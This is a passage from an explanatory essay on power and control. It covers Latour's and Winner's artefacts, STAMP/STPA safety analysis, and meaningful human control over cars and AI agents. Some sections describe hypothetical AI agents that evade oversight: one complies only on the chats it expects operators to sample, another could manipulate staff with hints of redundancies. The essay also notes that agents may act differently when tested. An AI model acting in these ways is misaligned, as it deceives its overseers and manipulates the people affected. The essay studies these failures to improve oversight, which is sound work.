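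That defence seems right about the definition, but it doesn't resolve the practical difficulty Lukes identified. Observing an order is much easier than finding out what people would have wanted if they had grown up differently. Lukes must also distinguish wants that others have shaped against a person's interests from wants the person simply has. This is difficult because everyone's wants come partly from other people, including wants that nobody would call a product of domination.

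### Influence built into things

A person can influence others while absent, or even after death. The French sociologist Bruno Latour described how people delegate tasks to objects. A company that wants a door kept shut can ask everyone to close it, pay and supervise a porter, or fit a hydraulic closer. The closer works all night but makes the door harder to push. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) quotes Latour's remark that such doors discriminate against small children, very old people and anyone carrying packages.

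Latour's other well-known example is the speed bump. With a sign, a council can ask drivers to slow down for the sake of pedestrians. A bump also slows drivers who don't care about pedestrians but want to protect their suspension. If it raises the share of drivers who slow down from 0.3 to 0.8, the council that installed it has an influence of 0.5 over them, and keeps that influence even after every councillor has retired. The bump doesn't sense or correct anything, so it slows an ambulance as much as a sports car, whereas a police officer would wave the ambulance through.

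Langdon Winner (1986) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in 1980, that designs can settle questions of power in a community much as laws do. His most famous example is Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner claimed that Moses built about two hundred bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses, to keep poor and black people away from places such as Jones Beach.

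The bridges probably kept nobody away from the Long Island beaches. Joerges points out that the authorities already barred buses and trucks from parkways almost everywhere in the United States, and that ordinary roads also led to the beaches. Engineers told him that higher bridges would have cost a great deal for no benefit. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent fare was sending poorer families to Coney Island instead. In Dahl's terms, the bridges had about zero power while the ban on buses was in force, because buses could not lawfully use the parkways whatever the height of the bridges.

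Moses's intentions are harder to establish. Joerges traces the story to two interviews, one with an engineer who said Moses had told him to build low, and one with a planner, Lee Koppelman, who had measured some bridges and drawn his own conclusion. Thomas Haigh doubted the correction in a mailing-list exchange that Berry (2015) quotes. He was inclined to believe that Caro had been right at first and that buses later became lower. The story has also changed in retelling. Winner's *A Baleia e o Reator*, a preface to the second edition of his book, puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which Joerges describes as a separate motorway alongside the parkways.

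Winner's general argument does not depend on Moses. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000, while he was fighting the skilled workers' union. Unskilled men could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. By the time McCormick abandoned the machines three years later, the union was gone. The evidence of both motive and effect is better here than for the bridges.

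Other cases involved no hostile motive. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner accepts that nobody plotted this. Agricultural research had favoured large growers for decades, and the harvester suited them.

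Joerges concludes from the bridges that a built object has power only through authorisation, meaning the recognised rights of some people and not others to use it. This fits the parkways, where a ban excluded buses, but not the speed bump, which jolts everyone whatever their rights. Physical form also matters because it lasts. A legislature could have lifted the ban quickly, but the low bridges would then have kept buses off the parkways, the effect Winner claimed they already had.

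Some writers go further and claim that certain machines require a particular kind of authority. Winner discusses an 1872 essay in which Friedrich Engels argued that factory machinery would impose strict discipline on workers even after a revolution. Winner accepts a claim of this kind for the atom bomb, which he thinks requires a rigid chain of command, but considers the question unsettled for ordinary industry. The Durham faces are evidence against Engels's claim about industry, because two groups of men used the same machinery in the same conditions and one group largely managed itself.

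### Which control problem?

People who worry that technology is "out of control" may be worried about different things. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) compares several of these worries, beginning with Wiener's. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener thought that a creator can lose a game to its own creature if the legal moves are known, a rule scores them as better or worse, and the creature can adjust its play to score higher. A programmer can therefore write a game-playing program that learns to beat the programmer. Wiener connected this with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

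Elkus observes that the poem takes the side of the person who gave the broom its orders. In the social account, it also matters who the designer was, whether the designer's intentions were innocent, and whom the design left out. Elkus's example is Jessica, a teenager in a story by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity. She has an old hand-me-down laptop, no money for antivirus software and no time to learn about free alternatives, and someone eventually uses the laptop's camera and microphone to record her secretly. Nobody set out to fail her, but computer security developed in military and industrial organisations that expected attacks from foreign governments, and its products are often too complicated for someone in her position.

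Wiener's problem and the social one can occur separately. McCormick's machines did exactly what their owner wanted, so they did not raise Wiener's problem, but the moulders still lost their union because of them. An enchanted broom that floods the house is a problem for everybody in it, even if the household decided fairly to enchant it.

The two problems also need different remedies. The broom problem calls for better ways to specify the broom's task and to stop it, while Jessica's calls for giving people like her a say in the design, and they may disagree with one another. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described this difficulty in 1973, arguing that science deals with "tame" problems, whereas problems of social policy are "wicked". People disagree about what a wicked problem consists of, there is no objective definition of fairness, and no answer is simply correct.

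In a wicked problem, people disagree about the reference value itself. An engineer can hold an office at 19°C but cannot calculate whether 19°C is fair to the clerk by the window. Rittel and Webber say that the search for scientific bases for social policy is bound to fail. This perhaps overstates the case, because many wicked problems have tame parts. A town may never agree on how to balance drivers' convenience against children's safety, but it can still measure whether a speed bump has slowed the traffic.

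### When origins do not explain results

Winner disputes the idea that knowing who designed a technology, and in whose interest, explains what it does. His essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) criticises social constructivists, who explain technologies by the social groups that shaped them, for their "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He says they explain why one design beat its rivals but seldom study how that design then affected people's lives.

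Elkus develops the objection with the history of the computer. Armies and bureaucracies greatly influenced early computers, but hippies and other nonconformists later adopted them for their own purposes. A historian looking for the origins has to decide whose interests count, and the military origin, even if correct, is not enough to predict what the hippies would do. Elkus suggests that social influences matter most while a design is still unsettled. Once it matures, its effects depend much less on the people who started it. Winner had similarly argued that the choice is widest when a technology is new, and that money, equipment and habit soon fix it in place.

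The bridge story, Winner's own most famous example, illustrates his objection by showing how the mistake happens. Its tellers saw few black visitors at Jones Beach, knew the builder was prejudiced, and connected the two through the bridges.

Something can influence people's behaviour without anyone intending it to. Elkus gives the example of users who learn to work around a software bug and eventually forget that it is one. On a larger scale, he describes armies that adopt information technology to decentralise, but end up with generals commanding corporals by video link. Neither case has a culprit, but it is still useful to identify the people who could fix the bug or turn off the video link.

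The socio-technical account seems to need two enquiries, one into how a design came about and another into what it now does. Dahl's measure helps with the second because it compares what people do with and without the design, regardless of why anyone built it.

### When one party is an artificial agent

Dahl limited his measure to relations among human beings, mainly to keep the subject manageable, but it can be applied to AI agents with little change. In one respect, agents are easier to study than senators, because a developer can run the same agent 100 times with an instruction and 100 times without it. If the agent does the job 80 times in the first set and 30 in the second, the influence of the instruction is about 0.5. The result may not hold for the next version of the model, though, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

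A developer can also shape a model's preferences more directly than one person can shape another's. A landlord can only encourage his tenants' staff to put up with the cold, whereas a developer can retrain a model and measure how its choices change. Retraining comes closer than anything a manager can do to an employee to turning the knob on Powers's gun, although it may also change dispositions that nobody meant to alter.

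AI agents can also influence people. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* that agents working with little oversight can shape human behaviour and redistribute authority. Suppose the landlord tells an AI agent to cut the gas bill, and the agent emails the staff to ask them to turn down the radiators when they leave. The instruction raises the chance of the agent sending this email from 0 to 0.9, and the email raises the chance of a clerk turning down the radiator from 0.3 to 0.8. If the landlord affects the clerk only through the email, his influence on the clerk is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.45.

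The agent resembles a speed bump in that it influences people's behaviour on the landlord's behalf, but it can also read the meter, see which messages worked and send better ones. The landlord has therefore delegated a whole control loop, and he may have feedback about the bill without knowing what the agent is telling the staff. If the agent finds that hinting at redundancies works best, he may see only that the bill has fallen.

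Donta and colleagues say that algorithms, data, organisations, regulations and social norms together produce an agent's behaviour. This is also true of almost any machine in an office, and they don't say how much each part contributes. A part's contribution can be estimated by changing it while keeping the others fixed. Suppose 30 per cent of clerks are persuaded at the start, a standard weekly email raises that to 50 per cent, and using the agent's messages instead raises it to 80 per cent. The agent then accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points gained. Deciding who should answer for those 30 points also requires asking who chose the agent, who could have read its messages or stopped it, and whether the clerks had anyone to complain to.

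## How can feedback and social influence be put in one model?

Safety engineers have gone furthest in combining the two accounts, largely because accidents forced them to. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records soon led them to study the operators and their displays, so they brought in psychologists. The group went on to study the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and eventually the lawmakers who try to influence managers. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, concluded that safety was still a control problem, but one that involved every level of society.

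### From government to the car deck

Rasmussen's model is a hierarchy of controllers above a hazardous process. Governments pass laws, regulators turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn the policy into plans, and staff act on the plans. Information travels back up as work logs, incident reports, accident analyses and public opinion. Everyone at the middle levels is therefore both a controller and part of what someone else is trying to control.

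The levels also change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, then management, then legislation. A regulator who relies on accident reports about an older generation of equipment is acting on outdated information, much like the heating unit that kept responding to a reading one period old.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Rasmussen traced the conditions for the accident to decisions in separate departments and firms. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ship carried too many passengers, all of which reduced its stability. The ferry company had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the docking procedure was different, and was putting crews under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see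 how all the decisions combined.

Rasmussen thought such decisions follow a pattern. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe, even when there are safety campaigns to counter it. People almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule, but punishing that person does not change the pressures that caused the drift.

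### Accidents in which nothing broke

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed similar ideas into a general model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older safety methods treat an accident as a chain of failures and try to stop parts from failing. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that these methods miss many accidents involving software, because software can do exactly what its developers intended and still be dangerous. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, where an explosion occurred in 2014, features that the designers had deliberately included in the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control.

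In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when the controls don't enforce a constraint, whether or not anything has broken. One analysis can therefore cover both equipment and management. At the Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, alarms and level sensors did not work, and the control board gave the operators inaccurate information. The company's culture also discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. STAMP treats a broken sensor and an unreported problem as the same kind of fault, because each leaves a controller without feedback. They need different repairs, because a technician can replace a sensor, but managers under pressure to save money may not want to hear about problems.

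The model can also be used outside factories. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2016) applied her methods to the loss of an American helicopter to friendly fire, the recall of the painkiller Vioxx and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply.

### Hazard analysis in four steps

STAMP explains why accidents happen. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure, based on STAMP, for finding possible accidents in advance.

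1. Analysts list the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up.
3. They work out when each command would be unsafe. It may be missing when someone needs it, given when it should not be, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time.
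4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

Many loss scenarios involve a faulty "process model", which is the controller's picture of the system it controls. This is more than a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, which can be just a rule. Suppose a gauge sticks at half full while a tank fills up. An operator who trusts the gauge may leave the drain closed, start a second pump, open the drain too late or pump for too long. One false belief can therefore lead to all four kinds of unsafe action, even though the operator reasons correctly from it each time.

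The procedure takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, point out that a small system with only 20 commands can have 20 × 4 = 80 unsafe actions. With four types of scenario for each, that makes 320 scenarios to write and keep up to date. It is less clear how much this work improves safety. Supporters report that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss, but finding more hazards helps only if somebody acts on them, and Leveson says that scientific comparisons with the older tools are only beginning.

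### An AI agent that looks for bomb threats

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an imaginary intelligence agency that has legal access to the chat groups of terrorism suspects. An AI agent reads the messages and alerts a human intelligence officer when it detects a plan for a bombing. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

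In this analysis, the intelligence officer is part of the controlled system, along with the AI agent. The controllers are human operators who supervise the monitoring. They can update the AI agent, add or remove suspicious terms, require extra screening of flagged chats or shut the AI agent down. Their feedback comes from samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and from news of bomb plots that they get from other sources. Barrett and colleagues find an example of each kind of unsafe action.

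| Kind of unsafe action | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| Not given | They leave an inadequate AI agent running without changing it |
| Wrongly given | They update an AI agent that did not need it and introduce new errors |
| Mistimed | They withdraw or modify an inadequate AI agent too late |
| Wrong duration | They withdraw the AI agent but return it to service before it is safe |

The sampling gives the operators weak feedback. Suppose the AI agent leaves 10,000 chats unflagged, one of them contains a plot, and the operators read 100 at random. They have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Even if the AI agent misses 20 plots, the chance that this rate of sampling catches at least one is only 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The operators could go a long time without finding a mistake and conclude that the AI agent makes none. News from other sources might correct them, but perhaps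 only after an explosion.

Some of the scenarios involve ordinary human weaknesses. The operators may miscalculate the AI agent's error rate, or depend on the agent so much that they tolerate its mistakes. An update may take so long to approve that the plotters have already changed their code words.

Other scenarios arise because the AI agent can learn or have goals of its own. In one, it discovers patterns that indicate a plot better than the operators' list of terms does, and uses those instead. The operators notice that it has ignored chats containing listed terms and order it to go back to the list, which makes the monitoring worse. In another, it works out which chats the operators will sample and follows their instructions only for those. Operators who judge the agent only by whether it seems to follow the list will correct it in the first scenario, where it is doing well, and leave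 it alone in the second, where it is doing badly. The case is hypothetical and can't show how often such things happen, but it does show that better sampling would not be enough. The operators also need some way to find out why the agent flags particular chats.

### Safeguards that weaken together

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public documents to model a generic AI company whose engineers write software with an AI coding agent. It applies STPA and two related methods. Analysts use STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) to check a written plan for missing controllers and feedback. They use FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result.

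The STECA analysis found important actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including pausing or restricting a model. The public documents named an official who could widen a model's use inside the company, but nobody who could narrow it. Such people may well exist without being named there. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and found that a correct order to stop the AI agent can come too late to prevent harm because an alert waits in a queue or the company's decision procedure is slow.

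The FRAM analysis comes closest to Rasmussen's drift. Over several months, a company grants more exceptions to its access rules, removes alerts that have never caught anything, and keeps the same review requirements while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure for productivity, so safeguards that were meant to back each other up weaken together. If two checks each miss a tenth of faulty code changes, one in 100 gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if they come to miss the same changes. The AI agent's explanations can have a similar effect, because a reviewer who reads them with the code tends to confirm the agent's account instead of judging the code independently.

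Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. Doing so would require records that only the companies have. They also note that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same documents, and that FRAM assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

### Asking outsiders to correct the map

STPA analysts usually consult the people who design and run a system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) also consulted outsiders. They studied Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible for benefits. The eight participants came from the city government, the municipal ombudsman's office and two civil society organisations. Six annotated a map that the researchers had based mainly on the city's public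 register of algorithms.

City staff added the politicians who commission and approve such systems, and civil society staff added further routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the courts. The register had left these out. The researchers then used the expanded map to write loss scenarios. In one, out-of-date records lead Avola to give the wrong advice, and a caseworker who trusts the program accepts it. The applicant complains, but the city handles complaints one at a time, so nobody notices that many have the same cause.

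The city's assessment made this scenario more plausible. Asked how it measured Avola's errors, the city replied that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". It was confident about a variable that it did not measure. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and no benefit applicants or software developers took part in the mapping. Still, the mapping took only a few hours with six people and exposed gaps in feedback that the register alone would not have revealed.

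### From one operator to the whole planet

*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) starts with a single operator and works outwards. It treats control as influence above a threshold, strong enough to produce the situation the controller prefers. Its diagram has a feedback loop at the centre, such as a driver and a car, surrounded by larger layers for connected systems, organisations, societies and the planet.

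Chemical engineers study accidents with bow-tie diagrams, which put a dangerous event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Flemisch and colleagues put any critical situation at the knot, so that their diagram can also help people design a system. Time runs from left to right. A driver at the knot has direct control. Lawmakers, on the left, have indirect control because they write rules for situations that have not happened yet, and courts, on the right, judge the results. Sometimes an outer layer has direct control too. During the raid on Osama bin Laden, for example, the president could have called off the mission from the White House.

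Leveson lists ordinary bow-tie analysis among the older tools whose assumptions about accidents are now incomplete. Flemisch and colleagues mostly avoid that objection because they use the bow-tie for more than chains of failures and add feedback at every layer. Their diagram shows more clearly than a control structure how decisions made years apart affect the same moment. They also say that "good" and "bad" outcomes depend on whose reference values one uses. But their model, which they call a "rough mindmap", has no procedure like STPA's for deriving what could go wrong. They also concede that indirect control weakens with time and complexity until most people would no longer call it control.

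### Systems that are hard to draw

Barrett and colleagues studied one simple loop in operation, with human controllers. They say their work does not yet fully address systems with many AI agents, systems that modify their own training or architecture, systems with no single controller, or controllers that are part human and part AI.

These cases are difficult partly because a control structure is a fixed drawing. If 100 AI agents can all message each other, there are 4,950 pairs, and the pairs that matter may change from hour to hour. An AI agent that rewrites its own code can make the drawing out of date without anyone deciding to change the system. In a market, many people affect the price but nobody is in charge of it, so it is unclear who should receive the feedback or enforce a constraint.

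Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work for an AI system far more capable than people. If nobody could control such a system, designers would have no effective control structure to draw. But they think finding this out beforehand could show designers that they should not build the system.

### Whose losses are on the list?

A control structure shows who can give instructions to whom and who hears about the results. It doesn't show how much difference an instruction makes, which Dahl tried to measure, or whether the person giving it has the right to do so. If the office staff had voted for 19°C instead of having the landlord impose it, the arrows between landlord, thermostat and boiler could be the same.

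Analysts using STPA account for people's interests in the list of losses they want to prevent. In the chat-monitoring example, the only loss Barrett and colleagues set out to prevent is an explosion. They also want to limit false alarms, and one entry in their tables mentions the people such alarms would affect. But they treat privacy mainly as a source of danger, in a scenario where an AI agent trained to value privacy doesn't flag chats that would identify the people in them.

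If the analysts add a second loss, the arrest of an innocent person, then making the AI agent more sensitive can be an unsafe action of the "wrongly given" kind, even though it seemed a good way to catch more plots. The control structure would also need a way for the arrested person to challenge the flag. Both changes are easy to make in STPA, but someone has to propose them, and the people in the chats don't know the analysis is happening.

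Rasmussen's ladder also leaves out some upward influence. It shows information passing upwards, but companies also lobby the governments that regulate them and threaten to move elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues recognise that powerful interests may stop a controller from switching off an AI system. They treat this as a failure of control, but for the people with those interests, control is working well. Similarly, a control structure for the British coal industry could show that stopping the Haighmoor research cut off useful feedback, but not that the board was worried about losing power.

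The ombudsman's staff in the Dutch study had a more basic objection. They added less to the map than anyone else, and one described mapping as "a completely different way of thinking" from their work, which starts from the person affected. Another said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues accept that such maps cannot capture the human story. They also consider mapping political, because what appears on a map depends partly on who has the power to decide what people document.

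Adding affected people to the map, and giving them a channel to someone who can change the system, can meet part of this objection. A city could even adopt the constraint that no eligible person is refused benefits. The map still would not show what the city owes someone it has wrongly refused, or whether the eligibility rules were fair. A program that applied an unjust rule without error would look safe until someone listed the injustice as a loss.

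## When does a person in charge of an automated system really control it?

A control structure can show an arrow from a person to a machine even if the person could never act on the machine in time. Engineers call it supervisory control when the machine runs the inner loop and the person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. The term is associated with Thomas Sheridan of MIT, who studied remotely operated undersea equipment in the 1970s. On a ship with an autopilot, for example, the officer chooses the course and the autopilot works the rudder.

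Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five tasks, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A ship's officer, for example, plans a route, teaches it to the autopilot by entering it, monitors progress, intervenes if a fishing boat crosses the bow, and learns from the voyage how to plan the next one. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to odd readings.

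### The work that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones nobody knew how to automate. People also have to watch for the machine's rare failures, and because they seldom do the work by hand, they lose the skill they need when one occurs. A pilot who takes over from a failed autopilot has to fly an aircraft that is already behaving oddly, perhaps with little recent practice at flying by hand even in normal conditions.

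Cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves but need a driver to watch the road have the same problem, as Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. Earlier research on Tesla's Autopilot found that long-term users began to look around like passengers, and that some slept at the wheel. Even an awake driver needs 8 to 15 seconds on average to take in the traffic after a signal to take over. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 240 to 460 metres in that time.

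Someone who reviews an AI system's decisions at a desk has more time but no less trouble staying alert. Suppose the system makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and the reviewer checks 200 a day. The reviewer will get about one mistake a week, and someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. That person's approval record would look almost the same as a careful reviewer's. An employer could test how carefully reviewers check by planting known mistakes, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, and real ones are equally easy to spot, then 40 per cent of the real ones get through, or about one in every 2,500 decisions.

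Spotting a mistake does not help if the reviewer can't stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the rejected change goes ahead, from a gate, which alters what happens next. By Dahl's measure, an advisory reviewer has zero power over a change that goes ahead whatever they decide. People may still blame the reviewer afterwards. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) warns that people who supervise drone swarms in disasters can keep formal responsibility after losing any practical means of interrupting the swarms. The operator nearest the system then tends to be blamed. Researchers call this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

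### From free will to weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had similar worries. One group, Article 36, used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 the idea was a central theme of United Nations talks (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Most people at the talks could agree that a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have such control, but they have not agreed on a definition.

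*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition of control on a theory of free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions. They called it guidance control and argued that it depends on the process that produces an action. The process must respond to reasons. This condition can fail when a person with agoraphobia knows that they ought to go out and help someone lying injured in the street but finds it almost impossible to do so. The process must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still meets this second condition, because they chose to rely on the coin, and so they can't blame it for the result.

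Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both requirements to people and machines together. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Likewise, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

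Good results do not prove tracking. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

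Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a commander could have meaningful control without one, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink. But they doubt existing military procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its behaviour near civilians and its resistance to tampering, and also feel responsible for what it did.

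### A car that fails one condition at a time

A driver is using driver assistance on a motorway. She has read the manual, knows that the car sometimes mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, keeps her hands on the wheel and accepts that she must answer for any accident. The car brakes hard under a bridge on an empty road before she can react. Tracing holds because she understands the car and answers for it, but tracking fails because the car responded to a shadow, which was no reason to brake.

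Another driver hires the same model and takes it on a road where it handles everything well, including lorries and roadworks. The car does what he would want and what traffic laws require, and would still do so if the traffic were different. He assumes that it would manage equally well in a town centre, and may not learn otherwise until he drives into one. He also assumes that the manufacturer is responsible for accidents. The engineers know that the car would not manage in a town centre, but they regard accidents as the driver's responsibility. On this road, therefore, tracking holds but tracing fails.

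A car can also track some of a driver's reasons and miss others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio examine cars like these in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* and sort reasons by how close they are to the action. A reason to slow down for the lorry ahead is "proximal", while a plan to get home safely rather than quickly is "distal". A car could track the proximal reasons by braking, merging and giving way correctly throughout a journey, but miss the distal one by driving as if the driver were in a hurry.

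### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana and colleagues looked for both conditions in interviews with 103 people who used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version that also made turns and drove in cities. The Zoom interviews averaged 78 minutes and covered safety, trust and everyday use. The interviewers never mentioned meaningful human control, so the drivers could not tailor their answers to it. Most of the drivers came from Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they were probably more enthusiastic and careful than the average owner.

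Tracking failed when the technology reached its limits, in bad weather and on poor roads. It also sometimes failed when the car performed adequately by technical standards but not in the way its driver wanted. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they were and which of the two systems they were using. Tesla had warned Beta users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Drivers who accept this warning know they are responsible, but it does little to help them predict when the software will do the wrong thing.

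Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues' *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) is an earlier analysis of 99 of these interviews. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task close to a word about safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. The following totals combine their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

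| What the driver described | Car did what the driver expected | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting the car | 22 | 2 |
| Not trusting the car | 1 | 9 |

No passage described a driver feeling unsafe when the car did what the driver expected. But in 13 of the 50 safety passages where the car did not do what the driver expected, the driver felt safe anyway. Some of these drivers could easily override the car. One kept a foot on the accelerator to cancel any sudden braking. Others assumed the car's choice was better than their own. One described the car moving into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

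The driver with a foot on the pedal is part of a working feedback loop, so the driver and the car together may track reasons that the car alone misses. The driver who defers to the car no longer treats disagreement as a warning. This did no harm in the faster-lane case, because the car's choice went against what the driver expected at that moment but fit the driver's wish to arrive sooner. The same habit would be dangerous if the car were wrong. The counts can't show how common either attitude is, because they are of passages rather than drivers and depend on what people remembered and on a keyword search.

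Suryana (2026) claims, in one of the short statements attached to the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" may be too strong, since training might also help, but the claim fits Bainbridge's argument. If it is even roughly right, making a car more reliable will make its driver a worse supervisor, because the driver will perceive less hazard.

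### Whose reasons, and which ones?

A car that won't exceed the speed limit for a driver in a hurry is tracking the reasons of the legislature that set the limit, not the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to human beings, who may be designers or lawmakers as well as users. They accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a particular car meets it. They would require cars to obey traffic law and some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. The Tesla counts cover only the drivers' expectations, so they may miss manoeuvres that the driver found smooth but that frightened a cyclist.

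A related dispute is whether the relevant reasons are "motivating" ones, which actually move people, or "normative" ones, which count in favour of an action whether or not they move anyone. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues for normative reasons. The choice affects one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, in which a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he or she knows can't comply with the laws of war. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is culpable. If only normative reasons matter, the weapon seems to be outside meaningful human control even though the attack goes as planned. That is odd for an account of control, though it may suit an account of why control is worth having.

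Veluwenkamp raises another difficulty with the normative reading. Some normative reasons, such as the reason to prevent suffering, may apply to everyone. A system that tracks them does not track any particular person's reasons, so we can't tell from the tracking who is responsible.

### Is it control if nobody can intervene?

Suppose engineers build a car that always acts in line with the right moral reasons, and then remove the brake pedal and every other means of stopping it or changing its software. The car satisfies the tracking condition. If one of the engineers understands it and accepts responsibility for it, it satisfies the tracing condition too. One could still object that nobody controls the car, even though it behaves well, because nobody can intervene. Similarly, in Chin and colleagues' example, the sun rises every morning as people want, but nobody controls it.

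Tracking can partly meet this objection when the reasons belong to people who can change their minds. The sun would rise even if everyone wanted darkness, but a system that tracks people's reasons behaves differently when those reasons change. This requires a channel for the new reasons to reach the machine, such as a signal that gives the car a new speed limit. On the normative reading, the channel may not help, because a car that follows the reasons people ought to have will ignore its passengers whenever it classifies their reasons as mistaken. The passengers must then hope that the classification is right. Nyholm's list treats following someone's wishes and being open to intervention as separate aspects of control. This seems the clearest way to describe the sealed car, which may follow someone's wishes fully but allows no intervention.

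Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest to requiring intervention when they explain that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not just someone to blame. These people can act in advance, however. If automated cars can't deal safely with cyclists, for example, a city can build separate lanes. In engineering terms this is open-loop control, unless somebody counts the accidents and changes the lanes when necessary.

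### Oversight before the agent acts

AI agents make it even harder to intervene at the right moment. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, writes routine replies and declines meetings. If the agent handles 40 items an hour, it handles 320 in an eight-hour day, and checking each for one minute would take her 5 hours and 20 minutes. She might as well answer the messages herself. But if she reads only a weekly summary, she may not learn of a leaked manuscript until after it has circulated.

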